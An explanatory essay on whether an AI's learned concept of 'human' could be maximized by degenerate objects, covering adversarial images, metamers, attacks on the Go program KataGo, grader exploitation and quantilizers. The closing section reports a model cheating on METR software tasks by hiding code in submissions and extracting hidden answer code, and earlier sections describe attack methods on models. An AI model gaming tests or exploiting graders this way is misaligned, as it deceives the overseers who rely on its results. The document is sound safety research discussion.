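Starting from photographs unlike those in the training data reduced the success rate only slightly, to between 51 and 55 percent. Starting from random noise, the closest this experiment came to the cat test, raised it to 70 percent. But Gaziv and colleagues note that the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories. As with the fooling images, viewers could not answer "none of these".

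When the search targeted two animals at once, it often merged features of both in one picture, and viewers were divided over which animal they saw. A maximizer whose goal combined several human qualities might likewise produce a recognisable mixture that nobody would want.

The robust classifiers did not match people completely. Alterations typically had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as they misled a second robust network. The classifier trained at ε = 10 was no closer to people than the one trained at ε = 3, and its alterations disrupted people's judgments less. The experiment supports Christiano's expectation about altered photographs, but it suggests that increasing ε alone would not close the remaining gap between classifiers and people.

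Another measure of similarity to human vision is shape bias. Researchers show a classifier pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and count how often it goes by the shape. In the discussion under *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a commenter quoted a shape bias of 87 percent for a vision model with 22 billion parameters and 96 percent for people. The commenter suspected that the model's score partly reflected deliberate efforts to make models more human-like. Another commenter credited the model's size, but thought it still had adversarial examples, which would look less odd to people.

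### Images a network cannot tell apart

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep recognizing a dog after changes that people would ignore. It doesn't directly teach the network to reject things that no person would call a dog, so the network can still classify a degenerate object as a dog.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested for it directly. In research on human perception, metamers are different mixtures of light that look exactly the same colour because they have the same effect on the eye. A model metamer is an image that has nearly the same effect on a network, at a chosen stage of its processing, as a particular photograph.

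To make a metamer, the researchers recorded the network's activity at one stage in response to a photograph. They then adjusted noise by gradient descent until it caused nearly the same activity at that stage. Every later stage then matched too, including the final label. About 20 people in each experiment sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

People recognised metamers from the early stages of ten ordinary image classifiers, including five trained on larger datasets, but did little better than chance with metamers from the last stages. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results.

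These images almost exactly fit the definition of a degenerate object, because each one scores about as high as a real photograph and people can't tell what it is. They matter most for an AI that cares only a little and would accept anything that scored as high as a real person. The search began with noise and stopped when the network could no longer distinguish the result from the photograph. It was not designed to favor images that took few resources to make, but it was not designed to favor ones that would seem strange to people either.

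Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise in every image classifier that Feather and colleagues tried, while training on random alterations of the same size did not. Adversarial training also helped more than adding a preference for smooth images to the search. But late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images in every network, even though having only 16 categories to choose from makes correct guesses easier.

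This result is less favourable than the one Engstrom and colleagues had reported for a very similar procedure. They started from noise or another photograph and adjusted it to match the original photograph's effect on the layer just before the decision. With robust networks, the resulting images resembled the original. They judged this by eye, whereas Feather and colleagues measured how often people named the right category. Both findings can be true if many of the images look roughly right but lack what a viewer needs to identify them.

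A network's resistance to attack did not predict how recognisable its metamers were. The correlation across 25 adversarially trained networks was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two other networks resisted attack about equally well, but the one redesigned to lose less information when shrinking an image had much more recognisable metamers. Researchers therefore can't rely on the usual robustness tests to rule out degenerate objects.

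Networks trained on much more data are better at recognising drawings and silhouettes, but this ability did not correlate significantly with how recognisable their metamers were to people. Training a network to rely on shape did not make its metamers more recognisable either. The rise in shape bias to 87 percent is therefore weak evidence about whether a large model would classify noise as a dog.

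Other networks usually failed to recognise an ordinary network's late metamers, and people tended to recognise the same ones other networks did. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the problem comes from quirks of individual networks, and that adversarial training removes some of them. Engineers could therefore use a second network to check the first, but an AI acting on its own concept of "human" would have no such check unless it cared about getting one.

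### Whether human perception would pass

The cat test may also be unfair if people would fail it. Nobody knows what would most strongly activate a person's concept of a human, yet people recognise and care about one another. If human concepts also have strange maxima, then having such a concept isn't enough to make a mind replace people with degenerate objects.

The closest biological experiments maximize the activity of neurons in monkeys' brains. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) evaluates a method that combines an image generator with a genetic algorithm. Researchers record how strongly a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex responds to each generated picture, and the algorithm creates the next set from the pictures that produced the strongest responses. The method doesn't need a gradient, which nobody can calculate for a living brain.

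*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze behavior* describes a generator for such experiments that can draw countless combinations of contours, spots, colours and textures. Many of these resemble objects or parts of objects in photographs, but others don't look like anything recognizable. A search using the generator can therefore find strange images, but only ones the generator can make.

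But these experiments maximize the response of a single neuron, which is more like maximizing one unit in a classifier than maximizing a concept. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little in common, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge. So if an experiment ended with an odd picture, that would not show that the monkey mistook it for anything.

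Studies of people's judgments are more relevant. Zhou and Firestone's volunteers could often guess a machine's label for a fooling image, but this may not mean that people respond to the same patterns. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attribute much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, made easier by having few answers to choose from. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

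Subtler alterations do influence people a little. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues had earlier studied people who saw pictures only briefly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), by Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, including Elsayed, also began with brief glimpses. Alterations designed to make networks assign a picture to a different category raised people's error rate by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points, compared with the same alterations turned upside down.

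They then removed the time limit. Viewers saw two versions of the same picture side by side and chose which looked more like, say, a cat, even if the picture showed something else. One version had an alteration that made networks more likely to classify it as a cat, and the other had the mirror image of that alteration. No pixel changed by more than 16 levels out of 255, and in some pictures the limit was 2. With nearly 400 people in each experiment, choices leaned in the networks' direction by about 3 to 7 percentage points.

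The effect is real but small, and it doesn't mean anyone mistook the picture for a cat. Gaziv and colleagues found much larger changes, probably because their alterations could be larger and came from robust networks. These studies show that human vision has errors or ambiguities close to ordinary photographs. Neither study searched for the image people would find most cat-like.

Feather and colleagues considered whether people might have metamers as odd as those of networks. Nobody can make human metamers by the same method, because it requires complete access to the brain's activity. The researchers doubt that people's are as odd, mainly because changes in training and design greatly reduced the networks' quirks, so such quirks can't be an inevitable result of recognising things. But a brain might still have some.

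The usual reply to the objection that the test proves too much is that people seldom optimize powerfully against their own perception. They meet other people and objects that exist for other reasons, and they can't compute what would look most human to them. An AI that could inspect its own network and build almost anything would not have these limits. On this view, human concepts look safe partly because no one has searched thoroughly for cases where they fail.

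The wormholes experiment gives this reply some support. It used a robust classifier as a rough model of human vision, and even a limited search with that model changed most people's answers. A search with a much more accurate model might produce far stranger images that people would still confidently call human.

However, the viewers in that experiment had less than a second to look and could only press a button. People don't normally decide what is human at a glance. One participant in the discussion of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argued that human eyesight does not cope with unfamiliar situations by itself, and that people manage by reflecting, experimenting and telling one another what they find. Someone who saw a convincing image of a person could walk around it or speak to it, and would change their mind if it turned out to be a painted board. The people and classifiers in these experiments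 had no chance to correct their answers.

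## Whether robustness holds against a stronger search

A robust classifier withstands changes of a specified kind and size, such as up to 8/255 in each pixel of a photograph. An AI deciding what to build would face no such limit. Its search could also be much longer and more sophisticated than the few hundred steps of gradient ascent that produced recognisable pictures from robust networks. Those pictures would be reassuring about such an AI only if learned concepts improved faster than the searches that exploit their errors.

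### Where the labels would come from

A commenter under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objected that adversarial training depends on knowing which alterations to permit and how to label them, and that people have no easy or reliable way to label radically new worlds. If the "attacker" is a superintelligence rearranging the universe, the commenter reasoned, the training presumably has to permit any alteration.

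People would only have to judge the worlds that the search proposed during training, but even those could be too many. One of the most robust image classifiers was trained on 500 million pictures. A person who labeled one altered picture per second without a break would need almost 16 years to label that many, and judging a possible future would take longer than a second.

The commenter also suspected that adversarial training treats symptoms by making a network rely less on particular features. They thought people probably need to work out how to reason about questions of value first, and then use that understanding to correct both human errors and the machine's.

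### Small pictures at great expense

Both the cost and the labelling errors show up in research on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels on a side. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel improves with scale. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures resembling CIFAR-10, and fitted formulas to the results. With ideal artificial pictures, one formula reduces to

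L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the network's loss, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same.

The formulas helped the team choose efficient settings. Their best network, trained on 500 million pictures, classified 73.71 percent of test pictures correctly under a standard set of attacks, up from the previous record of 71.07 percent. But the formulas predict that accuracy will level off near 90 percent. Training the best network took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, while matching people would take roughly 10³⁰, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

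To find out why accuracy would level off, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the network. Their average accuracy on the full test was 90.46 percent, assuming they would have got all the other pictures right, which is very close to the predicted limit. The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39 percent of those, the attack produced what looked like a different object, and most of the three made the same mistake as the network. So the assumption that a small change preserves the right label failed even within the permitted 8/255.

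Three researchers are a small sample, and the attacks targeted the network, so the study doesn't show how well people would resist attacks designed for human eyes. Still, the result partly supports Christiano, who expected adversarial training to work with enough capacity and data. More than a quarter of the network's remaining mistakes were on pictures that had also become unclear to people. If the formulas hold, a finite amount of computing would close the rest of the gap, which Yudkowsky doubted computing power alone could ever do. But the estimate extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude and covers only slight changes to tiny photographs. The amount of computing required also supports Yudkowsky's more practical forecast that nobody would have a competitive method in time.

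### Away from photographs

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested robust networks on images far outside their training. They took 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, ranging from an ordinary one to some of the most robust available. For each category, they started from random noise and used gradient ascent, with no limit on how far the image could move, until the classifier was more than 90 percent confident that the image belonged to that category. Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70 percent confident about photographs they classify correctly, so they were more confident about the images from this search than about typical real examples.

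Most of the images looked like noise. For four of the networks, Salvatore and colleagues show ten images, one per category. None was recognisable for an ordinary network or for one with 43 percent accuracy under attack. A network with 60 percent accuracy under attack produced a recognisable dog and horse, and one with 71 percent produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer.

They also estimated how varied the accepted images were, using the participation ratio

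d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of the images along one independent direction. If the images varied equally in three directions and not at all in any other, d would be 3. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. Photographs of one category had a d of about 10, and the images that an ordinary network accepted had a d of about 3,060. For the most robust networks it was about 250. Robust training had removed most of the excess, but because volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension, the networks probably still accept vastly more images than people would.

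A simplified model in the same study suggests why the usual robustness tests could miss this. If the accepted images form a large d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions, the average squared distance to it from a random image is roughly

(D − d)/6

since two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared, and moving within the ellipsoid can remove the difference in d of the dimensions. With D = 3,072, the result is 510 for d = 10 and 470 for d = 250. When the ellipsoid fills nearly every dimension, its limited size also matters, and the distance is about 50. In this model, a network with d = 250 is almost as hard to fool with small changes as one with d = 10, even though it accepts a far larger range of images.

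The experiment is biased towards noise because each search started from noise and stopped as soon as it passed the threshold. A longer search might have produced more recognisable animals. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an AI that accepts anything scoring above a threshold than about the highest-scoring object. On ImageNet, images from the more robust networks began to show recognisable textures and parts of objects, which fits what Engstrom and colleagues found when they maximized single units.

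Salvatore and colleagues ran the same kind of search on CLIP, which was trained on a very large collection of pictures and captions but without robust training. Photographs typically score about 0.3 for similarity to a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and plain noise scores about 0.25. The search found images that scored 0.6 but still looked like noise, even for a caption of random letters. CLIP's more varied training data did not prevent noise-like images from scoring higher than real pictures.

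### Go, where the rules supply the labels

The board game Go avoids both parts of the labelling objection. The permitted alterations are the legal moves, and the rules determine who has won, so nobody has to judge unfamiliar cases. Computer players are also far better than people at Go. If great skill produced robustness, we would probably see it there.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network estimates the chance of winning from any position, and before each move the program examines positions that could follow. Each position it examines is called a visit, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

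The researchers trained an attacker through repeated games against a fixed version of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not use its gradients. After training with about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, yet it lost to amateurs. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before.

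The error was general enough for people to exploit. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the attacker's games and won more than 90 percent of the time against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He could win even when he gave the program a nine-stone head start, which should make a professional practically unbeatable.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a new version that used 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47 percent of games against that version when it used 4,096 visits.

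In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was Wu's, which by then included more positions. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's can. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

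| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
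| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks all used rings, which differed in shape and in the stones inside them. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo had to learn to resist each one separately.

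*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested another design, ResTNet, against the ring attack. ResTNet combines a transformer with the older type of network. Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this kind as more robust than an ordinary network but still vulnerable.

The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* offers two possible explanations for such failures. KataGo might have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that some adversarial training could fix, or it might have so many errors that a new attacker could always find another. Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, an article about Tseng and colleagues' experiments, pointed out that the attacks on the nine-round and transformer programs were still ring attacks. That suggests one persistent misunderstanding, which better training might correct. But the gift attack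 suggests there are others, and nine rounds of training did not fully correct even the first.

Go is imperfect evidence about degenerate objects for two reasons. First, KataGo faced an opponent that gained from its mistakes, while an AI acting on its own concept of a human would have no opponent. Second, KataGo plays so well that the attackers could win much more easily by exploiting its errors than by playing well, whereas an AI looking for something that scores highly as human could find plenty of real people without exploiting any error. The results still show that a system can be far better than people on average and lack a concept that beginners learn easily.

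### Scale in language models

Tseng and colleagues list large language models among the systems that still fail badly on misleading inputs, despite rapid gains in average performance. So making the models larger had not made them reliable by 2024. It was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more from further growth. Tseng and colleagues recommended testing systematically how robustness changes as models become more capable.

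Bartoldson and colleagues note that the usual defense for models trained on small pictures searches for misleading inputs during training, which makes each step take about nine times as much computation. A similar increase would be a heavy burden for language models, which are already expensive to train. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that language models have their own version of the noise problem, with an enormous number of gibberish passages that would each lead a model to confidently predict a given next word.

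### Better concepts against stronger search

A more capable AI would probably have more accurate concepts, because it would need to understand people to predict what they do. It could also examine an object in many ways before deciding what it was. KataGo provides some evidence that thinking longer can correct a learned judgment. Wang and colleagues' attacker won 97 percent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, 82 percent at a million and 72 percent at 10 million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. But in Go, looking ahead eventually shows which stones the opponent captures, and the rules determine how that affects the result. An AI could look ahead and discover that a degenerate object never speaks, but whether that mattered would still depend on the AI's own concept of "human".

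Greater capability would also strengthen the search. The AI could consider and build more designs, and it could use its network's gradients, which the Go attackers succeeded without using. The search also has an easier task than the concept, because it only has to find one degenerate object that scores higher than real people. To prevent that, the concept has to score every degenerate object within reach correctly.

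A simple model shows which rate of improvement matters. Suppose the search effectively covers k possible objects, and a share p of all possible objects are degenerate but outscore every real person. The search will then find about kp of them. If each new generation of AI multiplies k by a and divides p by b, the expected number after n generations is

kp(a/b)ⁿ

Suppose kp, the expected number of errors, starts at 0.01 and the search becomes ten times as strong in each generation. If errors become only five times rarer each time, kp doubles every generation and passes 1 after seven generations. If they become ten times rarer, the risk stays at about 1 percent per generation, or about 63 percent over 100 generations. If they become 100 times rarer, the total risk stays below about 1.2 percent however many generations follow.

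The prediction that the AI would produce degenerate objects would therefore probably fail if errors kept becoming rarer by a clearly larger factor than the search grew. But k can far exceed the number of objects the AI examines, because a guided search can quickly find errors that random testing would almost never find. If the search always found the highest-scoring object, the rarity of errors would give no protection, and the prediction would fail only if that object were a real person or something else that people would accept as one.

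In Go, researchers can measure the computing needed for a successful attack as a share of the computing used to train the defender. If concepts were improving faster than search, that share should rise with each generation of defences. Wang and colleagues' original attacker needed 14 percent. Against the program that had practised for nine rounds, the final-round attacker used 26 percent and the new attacker less than 5 percent. The attacks had different win rates, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no clear shift towards the defender.

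During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that faster ways of finding attacks would let developers train against many more of them, and that this might eventually produce a fully robust Go program.

All of this assumes that the AI's preference uses its concept of "human" as that concept improves. If training fixed the preference to an early version of the concept, b would stay at 1 while the search kept growing, and the search would eventually find any degenerate object within physical reach that outscored real people.

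## Whether an agent would choose what its detector scores highest

A search can find the input that a detector scores highest, but a detector is only one part of a system that acts. The five-step argument about an AI that cares slightly about people requires the whole system to look for whatever its concept of a human scores highest, and then build it. Whether the system would do this depends on what the AI's preference is about and how the AI chooses among its options.

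### The camera and the concept

Suppose an AI has a camera, a classifier that gives each picture a score for "human", and a world model, which is its running estimate of what exists and what its actions would lead to. Its slight preference for humans could be a preference for high scores from the classifier. In that case it chooses the action a that maximizes

E[s(o) | a]

where o is the picture the camera will take and s(o) is the classifier's score. Or the preference could be about what exists, in which case the AI maximizes

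E[u(w) | a]

where w is the state of the world and u(w) is how much the AI values it. E is the average over everything the AI is uncertain about.

The first AI could get what it wants by holding a fooling image in front of the lens. The second would gain nothing by doing this, because its world model would contain a printed card and no extra human. A participant in an online discussion of such preferences compared this to the difference between trying to make a million dollars and trying to convince yourself that you have a million dollars. Someone who wants the money could probably think of ways to fool themselves, but would have no reason to try them.

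The second AI could still be mistaken about what it sees, but it could check. Say the classifier is 99 percent confident that a printed board is a person, or odds of 99 to 1. The AI speaks to the board and gets no answer. If real people answer 999 times in 1,000 and boards seem to answer once in 1,000, the silence divides the odds by 999, and the AI's confidence drops to about 9 percent. If a second, independent check of the same reliability also fails, that drops to about 1 in 10,000.

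Fooling images and high-scoring static are therefore weak evidence about an AI that can inspect things thoroughly. They depend on errors in going from pixels to a label. Such an AI would count an object as a person only if its concept of a person were wrong, for example if it still counted the object after learning that it never thinks or answers.

That can't be ruled out, because u is learned too. KataGo, the Go program that lost to ring attacks, had the correct position of every stone and still misjudged who was winning. Likewise, a reward model receives the whole answer and can still give a bad one a high score. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says he now expects training to get some parts of an AI's preferences roughly right on familiar cases, but he expects their maxima to be far from where people hoped.

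A concept could also go wrong when the AI's way of describing the world changes. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that learns what lying is while it thinks in something like Newtonian physics, then switches to something like quantum mechanics. Its old concept may no longer apply in the same way. A concept of a person could have the same problem, and tests on photographs would not reveal it.

A simpler way to find out what a system considers most cat-like is to ask it. Carlsmith notes that current systems respond with quite reasonable pictures of cats. He still leans towards searching with gradients, because a system's answer may miss what it would score highest, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them. But he finds it conceptually unclear which test to use. Asking seems closer to how an agent plans when it thinks up options and compares them, while gradient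 search is closer to what an agent might do if it could read its own network and wanted the highest possible score.

### Wanting the thing or wanting the grade

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that many proposals for safe AI would deliberately create the wrong kind of preference. In these proposals, developers train an actor to want high grades from a grader that evaluates its plans. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the actor cares about the estimates instead of the diamonds, so it has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates. Turner was about 95 percent confident that developers would fail to train a grader that could withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader were reasonably smarter.

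He compares two imaginary children, one who cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and one who cares about working hard. The first has a reason to look for ways to impress her without working. The second is chatting with friends about a video game before school when he predicts that the conversation will distract him in math class, so he makes an excuse and leaves. He evaluates his plans along the way, but he isn't looking for the plan that would get the highest possible evaluation.

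Turner thinks real planning mostly means considering a few options and taking the one that seems best, as people do. Comparing every possible plan would waste effort. It would also mean considering the plans most likely to mislead the person judging them, and a sensible planner would rather not spend time on ideas designed to manipulate it.

The second child can still make terrible mistakes. A commenter imagined him reading popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that something like this could happen, but pointed out that the child would not be seeking out his own errors. Turner also accepts that an agent can deceive itself to satisfy one desire at the expense of another, as when someone who wants a gold laptop tells himself that buying it will help the economy. He expects this to stop once an agent is intelligent enough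 to settle such conflicts.

If Turner is right, an AI's concept of a human might have a bizarre maximum that the AI never looks for. Its liking for people could consist of habits of noticing them and making plans that go well for them. The fourth step of the argument, in which the AI builds whatever scores best, would then fail.

But an agent avoids its own errors only if it would recognise them as errors. The hardworking child has an idea of hard work that is separate from his rating of any particular plan, so he can discover that he rated a plan too highly. An AI whose only standard for what is human is its learned concept has no separate standard to check its ratings against. Turner observes that a fanatic for pink diamonds and a fanatic for white ones would both make diamonds. An AI's concept of a human might differ from people's in a similarly harmless way, or it might differ as much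 as glass does from diamond, and we can't tell which from his argument.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner said he thought very few objectives would avoid catastrophe if an agent ranked every possible outcome by them and brought about the top-ranked one. But he doubted that maximizing an objective was a good description of human goals. That description always fits in a trivial sense, since anyone can invent an objective that gives 1 to whatever happened and 0 to everything else, but such an objective explains nothing.

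He made a related point in a review of Grace's 2019 post on the fragility of value. He described fragility as how much worse the future gets when the motives of those who shape it change. That depends on how they act on those motives. Two AIs with the same flawed version of human values could produce very different futures if one maximizes and the other optimizes only mildly. People who disagree about whether value is fragile may therefore be imagining different kinds of AI.

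Wentworth preferred to separate the shape of the values from the behaviour of the AI. In the discussion of the review he suggested approximating the true value of a world near the best one, w*, as

u(w) ≈ u(w*) − ½ Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Each λᵢ measures how much a change along one independent direction matters. Suppose λ is 0.01 for hair colour and 10 for the ability to think. If an AI's mistaken concept moves its favourite world 2 units away in hair colour, the loss is 0.02. The same distance in the ability to think gives a loss of 20. An error does no harm in a direction the AI cannot move. Wentworth warned that this model has a long list of problems, but it does show why it is hard to judge the harm from an error in a concept by its size without knowing its direction.

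### Three ways to choose

A toy case with invented numbers shows how much the method of choosing matters. Suppose real people score 0.95 on an AI's concept of a human, while a distorted object scores 0.99 and takes a thousandth of the resources to make. Among the outcomes that ordinarily occur, one in a million is a distorted object of this kind, and real people make up the rest of the top 1 percent by score.

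| How the AI chooses | What it gets |
|---|---|
| Takes the highest score | The distorted object |
| Takes the cheapest thing that scores above 0.9 | The distorted object |
| Picks at random from the top 1% of ordinary outcomes | A real person at least 9,999 times in 10,000 |

The maximizer ignores how many resources each option takes and chooses the object because 0.99 is more than 0.95. The second AI accepts any score above 0.9 and chooses the same object because it takes the fewest resources. This search can also find errors in the concept, and it can find more of them than the maximizer's search can. If the distorted object scored only 0.91, the maximizer would choose a real person, but the second AI would still choose the object. The second AI is safe only if every imitation that takes fewer resources than a real person scores 0.9 or less.

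Raising the threshold would not help in the original case. At 0.96 it would exclude real people and still admit the object.

An AI that cares only a little about people has reason to limit the resources it devotes to them, so the version of the argument about using few resources deserves more attention than the version about getting the highest score.

If the preference is about the people already alive, like the kindness Christiano describes, a new object that scores 0.99 does not satisfy it, because the object is not any of those people. The AI also doesn't have to build people who already exist. To spare them, it only has to provide their upkeep and give up whatever else it could have done with the same matter and space. The AI could still be wrong about what it means for a particular person to survive or do well, but a search for objects that count as human and take few resources to make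 would no longer be relevant.

### How far a quantilizer protects

The third AI in the table is a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem she had in mind with the example of a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions in some ordinary distribution, such as the things people usually do, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

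Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property that makes this attractive:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

D(a) is how often action a ordinarily occurs, and Q(a) is how often the quantilizer chooses it. In the toy case, D is 1 in 1,000,000 for distorted objects and q is 1 in 100, so the quantilizer chooses them at most 1 time in 10,000. The score does not appear in the formula, so the limit would be the same even if the concept gave a distorted object a score of a billion.

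More generally, if ordinary actions lose an average of k to factors the score ignores, a quantilizer loses at most k/q on average. This bound holds when those factors can only make an action worse than its score. If they can also make it much better, Carey shows that the bound can fail and that plain imitation or plain optimization may have a better guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, though the real aim was to stay up and travel. A reinforcement learner that maximized the score leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, another learner trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. On all three tasks, the maximizers got high scores but did badly at the real aim, and the quantilizers did better at it. But only the strictest quantilizer on the hopping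 task did clearly better than copying the human demonstrations, and on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying.

These results support the idea that an AI can use a flawed score without being ruined by it. But the protection comes from the list of ordinary outcomes, and an AI able to remake the world would need a list that covered doing so. If the list consisted of every object the AI could design, distorted objects might be common. If they made up one in a hundred, the formula would allow the AI to choose them every time.

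Extra capability also weakens the guarantee. A quantilizer that takes the top 1 percent is about as selective as someone who looks at 100 ordinary plans and picks the best. One critic described a quantilizer as an optimizer that can specify its strategy in fewer than log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the fraction it chooses from. For the top 1 percent, that is less than 7 bits. To reliably find a plan that ordinarily occurs one time in a billion, the AI would need a q of about one in a billion. Distorted objects that occur one time in a million would then be a thousand times more common than the whole group it chose from, and the formula would give no protection. *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, presents the choice of q as a trade-off between effectiveness and safety.

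The risk also accumulates over repeated choices. If each choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a distorted object, an AI that made 10,000 independent choices would have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. That might matter little if each choice created one object among many people, but it might matter a great deal if each choice set the course of a civilisation.

According to a comment on a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. An AI that picked up a slight liking for people by accident would have no particular reason to be a quantilizer.

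Carlsmith gives the more familiar example of an honest person, who uses honesty as a filter, ruling out actions that are not honest enough and then choosing among the rest for other reasons. He thinks a filter needs less accuracy than a target, much as recognising an unusual cat needs a less exact concept than designing the most cat-like image. But a filter only rules actions out. An AI whose slight preference is a rule against harming people may leave them alone, whereas if the preference is a requirement to have some humans around, the toy case shows how the AI could meet it with something other than humans, using few resources.

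### Reflection and competition

An AI might start with loose preferences and later become more systematic. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen imagines a person who refuses free money on Tuesdays because they don't care about money that day. On Wednesday they will regret it and try to stop it from happening again. Gillen thinks competent research needs at least some long-term goals, and that these give an agent a reason to merge or remove its context-dependent goals. He is unsure how strong this pressure is, and expects it to vary a lot between inconsistencies.

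An AI's habit of being kind to whatever people happen to be nearby might not survive reflection. The AI could ask what the habit was for, decide that it valued humans, and then replace its loose preference with a search for the way to get the most of that value from the resources it used.

Competition pushes in the same direction. An AI that spends 1 percent of its growth on people grows more slowly than a rival that spends nothing on them. If the two start equal and the rival's resources grow by a factor 1 percent larger each round, the rival has about 21,000 times as much after 1,000 rounds. Surviving AIs would then tend to be those that had dropped their preference for people or satisfied it with as few resources as possible.

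An AI also has a practical reason to search. One of Turner's critics argued that an AI can avoid planning against a learned evaluation only if it has existing behaviour to copy or can practise and see real results. For a task that nobody has done and the AI cannot rehearse, such as rebuilding a large part of the world, it has to imagine outcomes and choose the one it rates highest.

Carlsmith doubts the more abstract form of this argument, which says that any agent without one consistent objective will lose out through contradictory choices. Agents can be consistent at each moment without pursuing the same outcome over time. Becoming more consistent may also help an agent less than other improvements would, just as a person who wants to succeed may gain more from exercise or a course in public speaking than from making their preferences consistent. But he takes seriously a simpler version,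 in which having to obey the law makes it harder for an AI to make money, so its pursuit of profit pushes it toward breaking the law.

These pressures make systematic search more likely, but they act mainly on how an AI gets resources. An AI could plan ruthlessly to outcompete its rivals and still treat its liking for people as a settled habit it had no wish to optimize. Reflection could lead it to protect the habit, since an AI that cared about the people it knew would have a reason not to become something that would replace those people. An AI without serious rivals could keep a slightly inefficient habit indefinitely. The pressure to remove such inefficiencies would be greatest where several AIs were competing closely and people couldn't enforce their own interests.

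### Agents that exploit graders

Recent AI agents will search hard for errors in a grader. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

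The cheating made the model's ability nearly impossible to measure. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, when it discarded those attempts. METR thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

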